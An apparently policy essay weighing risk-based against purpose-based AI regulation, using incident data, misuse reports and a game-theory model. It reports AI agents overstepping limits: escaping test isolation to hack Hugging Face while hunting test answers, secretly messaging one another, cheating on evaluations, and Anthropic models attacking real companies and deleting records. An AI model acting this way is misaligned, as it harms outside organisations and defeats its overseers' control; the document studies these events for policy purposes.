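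Amodei's appeal to governments to bind his industry is hard to reconcile with the view that self-interest is enough, since he heads a leading company. But he has interests of his own. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his appeal, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may like a limit on the pace of development that keeps everyone in their current positions. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and thinks a race for customers and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

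### What the companies have done

The best evidence that developers will restrain themselves is probably Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview, the model it shared through Project Glasswing, from the general public because it judged the model too good at hacking. No law required this, and Anthropic gave up sales. But in June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Hacking was also the kind of danger that self-interest works best against, because criminals could have started attacking companies with the model within days, and the public would have quickly blamed Anthropic.

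In February 2026, two months before it restricted Mythos, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. The two decisions can be reconciled because they carry different risks. Withholding one model for a while does the company limited harm, and it can end the restriction when it likes. But a company that promises to stop whatever its rivals do could lose its place in the industry, and it would probably have to keep that promise when the race was closest. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic later argued in a report that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, because the laboratory would fall behind without making the world much safer. In June its cofounder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reports.

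That reasoning may well be correct. If it is, a developer's good intentions won't reliably produce a pause when one is most needed, and only an agreement or law that covers its rivals would change that.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signatures don't prove that Anthropic is careless, but the alleged behaviour is close to what the race model predicts even of a company that sincerely fears disaster.

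Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), an updated version of the story, adds that OpenAI had delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

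A leading company gives its rivals time to catch up if it alone delays training, so Karpf's suspicion about speed limits doesn't explain Anthropic's six-week delay. Public criticism, the interests of new shareholders and real concern about safety might all have played a part, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered. OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence of foresight because it came after something had gone wrong.

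Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that researchers feared executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back even when this was costly. People who talk to a reporter anonymously may be more worried than their colleagues, so their accounts can't establish how common the fear is. But they know the companies from the inside, and they don't think that wanting to survive is enough to make their employers careful.

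### What would settle the question

It will take a long time for a clean safety record to be good evidence that developers' own incentives make them careful enough. If each release had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the earlier example, there would be about a 61% chance of getting through 100 releases without one, so companies could take far too much risk for years and still appear careful.

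Records of internal decisions would be more useful. Evaluators working inside the companies could count how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one, and check whether the answer changed when a competitor was about to release a model. The argument from self-interest would be much stronger if executives regularly accepted costly delays under pressure. If they approved delays only when the company was comfortably ahead, or only after an accident, that would support the race model.

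Anthropic's current delay is a small test of whether a developer's own incentives make it careful enough. The company plans to wait until at least January 2027 and says it will wait longer if necessary. If a rival released a clearly better model before then, Anthropic would have to choose between finishing its safety work and catching up.

Better estimates of the worst plausible harm would also help. If a developer could pay for the damage from the largest disaster its model could cause, lawsuits and insurance might give it nearly all the incentive it needs to be careful. Insurers could provide some evidence by stating how much damage they would cover and at what price. If an insurer covered everything short of a catastrophe, that limit would show roughly how large a harm must be before a developer's own incentives are too weak.

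## How much harm occurs without a malicious actor

A law aimed at malicious actors could prevent most harm from AI if most of that harm comes from people who misuse it, even if developers are often careless. The AI Risk Repository, a database kept by researchers at MIT and other institutions, sorts AI risks by whether anyone intends them.

### Risks on paper

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) built the database in *The AI Risk Repository* from other people's lists of risks. Their original search in April 2024 and early suggestions from experts produced more than 17,000 articles, of which 43 qualified. Further suggestions had added 31 documents by December 2025. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents.

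They then coded the risks by cause (a human or an AI system), by intent, and by timing (before or after deployment). A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if the harm is unexpected, and unspecified if the risk's source doesn't make the intent clear. In the March 2026 version, 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% unintentional, and about 30% unspecified.

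"Intentional" is much broader than "malicious" here, because it also covers companies that foresee harm and accept it for profit. Since the researchers code cause and intent separately, a risk can also count as intentional when an AI system causes it and no human wants the harm. Malicious people therefore account for only part of the 35%, and the size of that part can't be worked out from the published split.

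The even split also doesn't measure how much harm occurs. The repository counts risks listed in documents, so ten documents that each list fraud can add ten entries, and a disaster that has never happened counts as much as a scam that happens every day. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is. Their figures are good evidence only that people who study AI write about unintended harm as often as deliberate harm.

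### Incidents in the news

Records of actual events are more useful. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. Of the 988 incidents it has coded by intent under the repository's scheme, it lists 560 (57%) as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 as neither. These are only part of the collection, whose numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that none of the several classification schemes the database hosts has been applied to all of its incidents.

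MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify more of the same incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version with 1,498 incidents, sorted by type of harm. The largest group, with 567 incidents (38%), involves malicious actors. Another 314 incidents involve failures or limitations of AI systems, 243 involve discrimination or toxic content, and 196 involve misinformation. The remaining 178 concern privacy and security, people's reliance on AI, and economic or environmental harm. Some incidents in these other groups may also involve a malicious actor, such as a hacker who attacks an AI system to steal data.

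Both counts suggest that harm without a deliberate wrongdoer is common, but the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of intentional incidents has been rising. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or reliable enough fell. About half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices. Supporters of purpose-based rules can fairly cite this trend, since better technology seems to be reducing one kind of accident while making deception easier.

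The trend could also reflect what journalists notice. A faked video of a politician makes the news, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty tool may never learn why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases depend on news articles and voluntary reports, and that developers have little incentive to share what they find in their own systems. If companies' internal accidents go unreported more often than scams do, the databases understate the share of incidents that are unintentional. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the totals as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is sensible, but it doesn't help in estimating the unintentional share.

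The classification of incidents is also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested whether language models can classify incidents as experts do by comparing eight models with two human reviewers, but it used only ten incidents.

A bigger problem is that a single fake photograph and a system that affects thousands of people can each count as one incident. The hospital algorithm that Kaminski describes, which was biased although nobody meant it to discriminate, could be one entry in such a database.

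### Campaigns that companies caught

AI companies can detect misuse that never reaches the news. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* announced that the company had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America and to write forged "leaked" documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

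These campaigns have culprits with a bad purpose, as a purpose-based rule requires. But the operators appeared to be in Russia and Iran, where American or European prosecutors can't easily reach them, and the developer, OpenAI, found them and closed their accounts. It is also unclear how much harm AI added. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russians used the chatbot partly to update their bosses, and that OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

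Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more serious cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group used Claude, Anthropic's model, in operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. A Chinese company used it to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through over 4,700 fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. Six cases involved conventional weapons. In one of them, a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

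Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. The number of accounts it banned, 11.4 million in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026), can't be used for this either, because it includes bans for breaking any of its terms, such as the rules on which countries may use its products.

The September report also describes five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Some were studying how to alter dangerous viruses, and others were redesigning toxins. Several of the projects had state support. In one case, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. But Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm". The same research could lead to a vaccine, a painkiller or a weapon, and a user who wants a weapon has good reason to describe the work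 as medical research.

Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. According to Anthropic, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A court could not have learned the programme's aim by asking these researchers what their own aims were.

These cases are difficult for purpose-based rules even where a malicious actor may exist. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to users it has checked. That restriction would control a dangerous ability, even though the reason for it is fear of misuse. The dating apps raise a similar problem, because their instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single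 conversation revealed the fraud.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. AI agents running on the models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

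Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to investigate, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

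OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gives a fuller account. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. Its agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research computing clusters. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

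The test partly explains the agents' behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. They were supposed to work separately but found ways to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that some kinds of cheating became more common and earned rewards during the model's training.

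Most of the agents had already found the required answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the scoring would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the group went ahead.

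This is direct evidence that a system can do serious harm that its developer did not want. It is weaker evidence about everyday products, because OpenAI had told the models to attack software, though not this company's, and had lowered the safeguards that customers' versions would have had.

### Loss of control or negligence

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, used it to renew his call for an international ban on developing such systems. On this reading, the models' capabilities and persistence caused the incident.

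In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) blames the episode on an ordinary company cutting corners. She argues that OpenAI, in its first announcement, used its own failure to advertise the power of its models shortly before it was expected to go public. She cites security experts who blamed the company's controls, including Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". In her view, people who warn about runaway AI help the industry by believing its boasts, and they steer legislators towards the wrong remedies. Her example is a bill, introduced the day after the announcement, that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems.

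OpenAI's account, published a month after Klonick wrote, strengthens the case for negligence. A team at the company had noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this activity, and testing resumed.

The incident required both a careless company and a model capable of exploiting its carelessness. If OpenAI had made the same mistakes with a model that could only correct grammar, Hugging Face would have been unaffected. Klonick is persuasive about what OpenAI should have done, but less persuasive when she treats the models' abilities mainly as hype, since those abilities are why the same carelessness will be more dangerous next year.

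Neither reading includes a malicious actor. A supporter of purpose-based rules could reply that a negligent company is a kind of bad actor, and that the law should punish it. Howard already accepts liability for negligent toolmakers. But if "bad actor" includes anyone who takes too little care, the law has to state how much care is enough, and that depends on what the system could do. A company may reasonably leave a spelling checker connected to the internet while testing it, but not a model that can break into other companies' computers. The duty would then apply because of the hazard, whatever the company intended, which makes it risk-based even if a court enforces it only after the damage.

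Klonick proposes compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards, and liability for harm to outsiders. None of these requires proof of a bad purpose.

Supporters of purpose-based rules could better reply that the law can treat testing a model's hacking ability as a specific use and regulate it. Such a rule could have covered OpenAI's tests without burdening the maker of a chatbot for schools. But as with other lists of uses, legislators have to foresee the dangerous ones, and few laws mentioned this one before July 2026. Klonick observes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to what companies do with models internally.

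### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and, on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, and in September it published an assessment of all four, which together involved seven test runs. Each model's task was to hack a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

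- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped once it recognised that they were real.
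- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer accepted this explanation, and thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about the harm they might cause.

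Its best evidence comes from rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered information. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it attacked about as often. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

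In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

Negligence is a less complete explanation for Anthropic's incidents. The company says that proper isolation would have prevented all of them, so none would have happened without someone's mistake. But a person hired to test a fictional company's security would normally be expected to stop on discovering that the target was real, and most of the models didn't stop. In a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment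 and security efforts* (2026).

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This isn't the chance that a connected model will attack someone, because the 141,006 were runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and many models may never have had the opportunity. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its safeguards are on.

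### When agents work in groups

Two studies from late 2026 looked for harm in more ordinary work, where the agents had no instructions to attack anyone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in the exercise is fatal if a patient goes home untreated. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, that costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety goal and the budget.

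Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, also produced gaps, but Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from the model's capability or its behavior alone as a single agent.

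The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, but the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

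The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The company that assembles the team can carry out both parts of the remedy, which matters for deciding whom to regulate. A developer who tests the model on its own could miss the problem.

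In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which users compete for something limited, and compared one agent acting for everybody with a separate agent for each user. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with separate agents that could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
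|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes before a deadline | Value of changes accepted, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the remaining setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

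The failures differed between models. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often gave urgent patients a later appointment instead of moving a routine one, even when they had information showing the urgency.

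Simple changes helped a great deal, as in the sepsis study. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's result, when every clinic agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on relevant information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

Both studies show bad outcomes with no malicious participant, and the second is a small version of the structural risk that the flash crash illustrates. They are convincing about how groups of agents fail, but because they measure simulated performance, they can't show how often such failures hurt people outside a laboratory. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and tasks in which the agents could not meet every goal. The comparison in *Worse Together* with one agent acting for everyone also somewhat favors the single agent, since rival companies or strangers often won't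 let one agent handle all their affairs.

### Frequent harm and severe harm

Incident counts show which kind of harm happens most often, which may not be the kind that does the most damage. Suppose that 99 scams cost their victims $10,000 each and one accident costs $10 million. The scams make up 99% of the incidents but only 9% of the losses. A legislature that divided its effort by number of incidents would spend nearly all of it on scams.

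Severity can also be a reason to target malicious actors. Of the recent computer break-ins described here, the deliberate ones seem to have done far more damage. Criminals in Anthropic's misuse report stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took a limited amount of private data while looking mainly for test answers. A biological attack, perhaps the worst plausible harm in these records, would probably involve a malicious actor.

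The severity of harm is a better argument for paying attention to what models can do. Anthropic's report describes criminals using a model's ability to break into a company's network, and in OpenAI's test a model used that ability without serving anyone's purpose. Limiting that ability or detecting its use can help in both cases, while prosecution can deter only the criminals. The argument is much weaker for harms such as biased hiring, which depend more on how an employer uses a model than on how powerful it is.

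### Better records

The present data can't give a reliable percentage of harm that occurs without a malicious actor. The repository's "intentional" category combines harm that someone wanted with harm that someone foresaw and accepted, and its "unintentional" category combines harm caused by carelessness with harm that occurred although everyone took reasonable care. A useful record would separate these four kinds. It would also include how many people each incident hurt and how badly, so that a fake photograph and a faulty hospital system didn't count equally.

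Researchers would also need a better sample. Instead of starting from news stories, they could randomly select insurance claims, hospital errors or computer break-ins and check how many involved AI. Companies would have to report near misses, because a break-in that causes little damage may have the same cause as one that causes a great deal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which could give investigators evidence that never appears in the news.

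The most informative figure would be the rate of serious harm per million tasks that agents carry out for ordinary customers with normal safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests with reduced safeguards, and the records that Anthropic names in its search of 481 million transcripts come from tests, training and agent logs rather than customers' conversations. Purpose-based rules would look much more adequate than they do after the events of July if the rate in ordinary use were very low and criminals were responsible for most severe cases. Prosecuting malicious users would not prevent serious damage if agents kept causing it while doing routine work for honest customers.

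## At which stage of development or use a rule prevents most harm

Lawmakers can intervene while a developer is building and testing a model, when the developer releases it, when another company deploys it in a product, or when someone uses that product. Risk-based rules mostly apply at the first two stages and purpose-based rules at the last two, so the choice of stage is a large part of the dispute about what to regulate.

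| Stage | Example of a rule | Harm it can prevent | Harm it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal development | Keep hacking tests off the internet and protect the weights from thieves. | Break-ins during tests; theft of a dangerous model | Bias in a hiring tool that another company later builds on the model |
| Release | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before outsiders get access. | Easy access to those abilities for criminals | Damage during testing; dangers that appear after someone modifies the model |
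| Deployment | Test the finished product and limit what it may do without approval. | A payment sent by mistake; a faulty medical tool | Attacks by criminals who run a model themselves |
| Use | Prosecute people who commit fraud with AI. | Crimes by people who fear punishment or whom the police have caught | Accidents; crimes by people the police can't reach |

A rule that applies early can affect every later use of a model, but the people writing the rule know less about what those uses will be. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* lists several changes that a test before release can miss. Further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200, and connecting a model to new tools can give it abilities it didn't have during the test. If a system keeps learning after release, its test results gradually go out of date.

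Early restrictions can also block more good uses than bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, one image generator they tried refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict what AI can do only if other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is great, and the restriction can be narrow. On that test, limits on a model's ability to design new toxins are easier to justify than limits on its ability to write persuasive emails.

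### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A duty on one company can also change how careful another is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular field and can make it safer. The regulator announces any minimum safety levels at the start, and the companies agree how to divide the revenue before either invests.

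Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

- Developer's payoff = d × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²
- Specialist's payoff = (1 − d) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here s₀ is the safety of the developer's model, s₁ is the safety of the finished product, and d is the developer's share of the revenue. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, while c₀ and c₁ set each company's cost of safety work. Costs rise with the square of the safety added, so each improvement costs more than the one before. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

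Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it would gain in revenue, which happens at 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.50. Each company receives half of the 0.50 in revenue and spends 0.25² on safety, leaving it with 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, below its current 0.50. The developer then knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even without its help. The developer can therefore spend nothing on safety and still receive half of 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than the 0.1875 it had before. The specialist has to do all the work, at a cost of 0.16, and keeps only 0.04. This is still better than withdrawing, so the specialist complies, and the product's safety falls to 0.40.

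The table compares this rule with others in the same example.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

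A minimum for the specialist backfires in this example only if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest. From 0.50 upward, the law guarantees that the product is at least as safe as it was without a rule.

A strict minimum of 1 for the specialist alone doubles the product's safety, but the developer does only enough work to stop the specialist from walking away. The specialist earns nothing, and the developer's payoff more than doubles. Perault wants to protect startups by regulating uses instead of models, but many startups are specialists that build on someone else's model. In this game, a strict rule that applies only to them transfers money to the large company that supplies the model.

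### Why both companies might want a rule

With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, both companies earn more than they would with no rule. They could get the same result if both promised to reach those levels and kept their word, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it would without the deal, so it wouldn't agree to it.

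A legal minimum solves this problem by preventing the specialist from stopping early. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a "commitment device" because it makes each company's promise believable to the other. They suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

A contract could also work if the companies could define safety precisely enough for a court to tell whether the specialist had delivered it. A regulator would need a similar definition, so a law doesn't avoid the difficulty of measuring safety. But a law would let thousands of companies rely on one standard instead of each negotiating and enforcing its own.

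Laufer and colleagues prove two general results for games in which safety is the product's only quality, costs rise with the square of the work, and both companies receive some of the revenue:

- There is always some minimum for the specialist, below the safety level the companies would reach without a rule, that makes the product less safe.
- There is always some small amount e for which both companies gain if the law requires the developer to exceed its unregulated level by e and the finished product to exceed its unregulated level by 2e.

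In the example, each company gains 0.5e − e² from the second kind of rule. The gain is largest when e is 0.25, which gives the minimums of 0.5 and 1. It disappears when e reaches 0.5, and both companies abandon the product if e is above 0.75. The result therefore supports moderate rules on both companies, but it doesn't show that stricter rules are always better.

Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist also backfired in simulations of almost 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies choose both how well the product performs and how safe it is.

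### How far to trust the result

In the game, safer products earn more money, so both companies invest in safety even without a law. This assumption is realistic for a hiring tool whose buyers notice its mistakes, but much less so for a model that could help criminals attack a hospital that isn't a customer. Neither company's payoff includes losses to outsiders, so the game can show how a rule shifts work between companies but not how much safety the law should require.

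The specialist in the game can add safety but can't remove it. Real specialists can do both, so a rule on the developer alone may achieve less in practice than it does in the game. This is another reason to check the finished product.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a newer analysis, finds no backfiring. It considers one developer that supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training. In this setting, a minimum safety level increases investment in safety whether it applies to the developer or to the agencies, although a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

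Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and left out competition and the details of bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In the earlier game, the developer's share is fixed before it does any safety work, so it gets half the revenue however little it contributes. In Tsoy's version, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterward, so a less safe model earns a lower fee because it is worth less to the agencies. This seems closer to a market in which customers can see what they are buying before they pay.

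The backfiring result is therefore a good reason to avoid weak rules that apply only to specialists, but it is not strong evidence that any existing law has made AI less safe. The case for some duty on developers doesn't depend on this result, since Tsoy finds that the developer may still invest too little because other companies receive part of the benefit of its work. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, so neither analysis can show how to prevent the largest harms.

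### Harm before release

Both games begin with a developer that wants to sell its model, but a model can do damage before it has any customers. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only after release would have come too late. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the incident exposed flaws in AI regulation as well as in the companies' security.

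MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research. They cite a news report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. They say better isolation might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but a sufficiently capable model might escape the best isolation anyone can currently build. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026), Toh also argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors".

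These uses include ordinary work as well as tests. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets them. Developers may use such a system to write their software, run experiments and help design the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more power to act than public ones. For example, an internal version may comply with every request and be able to change the company's code or start training another model, none of which a customer's chatbot can normally do.

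Some laws already cover internal use. Kwon and Casper compared four laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026:

- California's SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents, but doesn't protect whistleblowers.
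- The EU's AI Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research.
- A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government enforce its requirements only after a company released a system to outsiders.

The law therefore covers some of what happens inside AI companies. But the two state laws rely on the companies' own summaries and provide no independent way to check them. They also leave key terms undefined, including how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before some duties apply.

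Proposals to go further vary widely. In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law that would place evaluators inside companies and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The Centre for Future Generations would have governments decide which systems are too dangerous to build and require guarantees of safety before development begins.

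Biology offers a precedent for regulating research itself. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced guidelines almost 50 years ago for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend this oversight to all biohazards, remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk research, and strengthen research institutions' biosafety committees. These rules apply because of what an experiment could release, whatever the scientists intend. NIH can make compliance a condition of its grants, but AI companies that pay for their own research have no such reason to comply, so similar rules for them would need a statute.

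### Objections to regulating internal work

Deciding when a model counts as new is harder inside a company, which can keep changing a system without announcing a version. Kwon and Casper explain that a single check may soon be out of date, but requiring a new one after every change could stop ordinary work. Under the EU's code of practice, the provider decides which changes are important enough to require another assessment. This makes the rule workable but gives the provider a way to avoid scrutiny.

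Regulators also have trouble monitoring AI systems that companies use only internally. Customers and outside researchers soon notice when a public model misbehaves, but only employees see most internal models. A regulator may not know which company to investigate until it has information that only an investigation would reveal. Inspectors inside the company could help, but each person given access increases the risk of espionage. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* therefore argues that governments need more oversight of internal models while protecting those models from rival companies, hackers and foreign adversaries.

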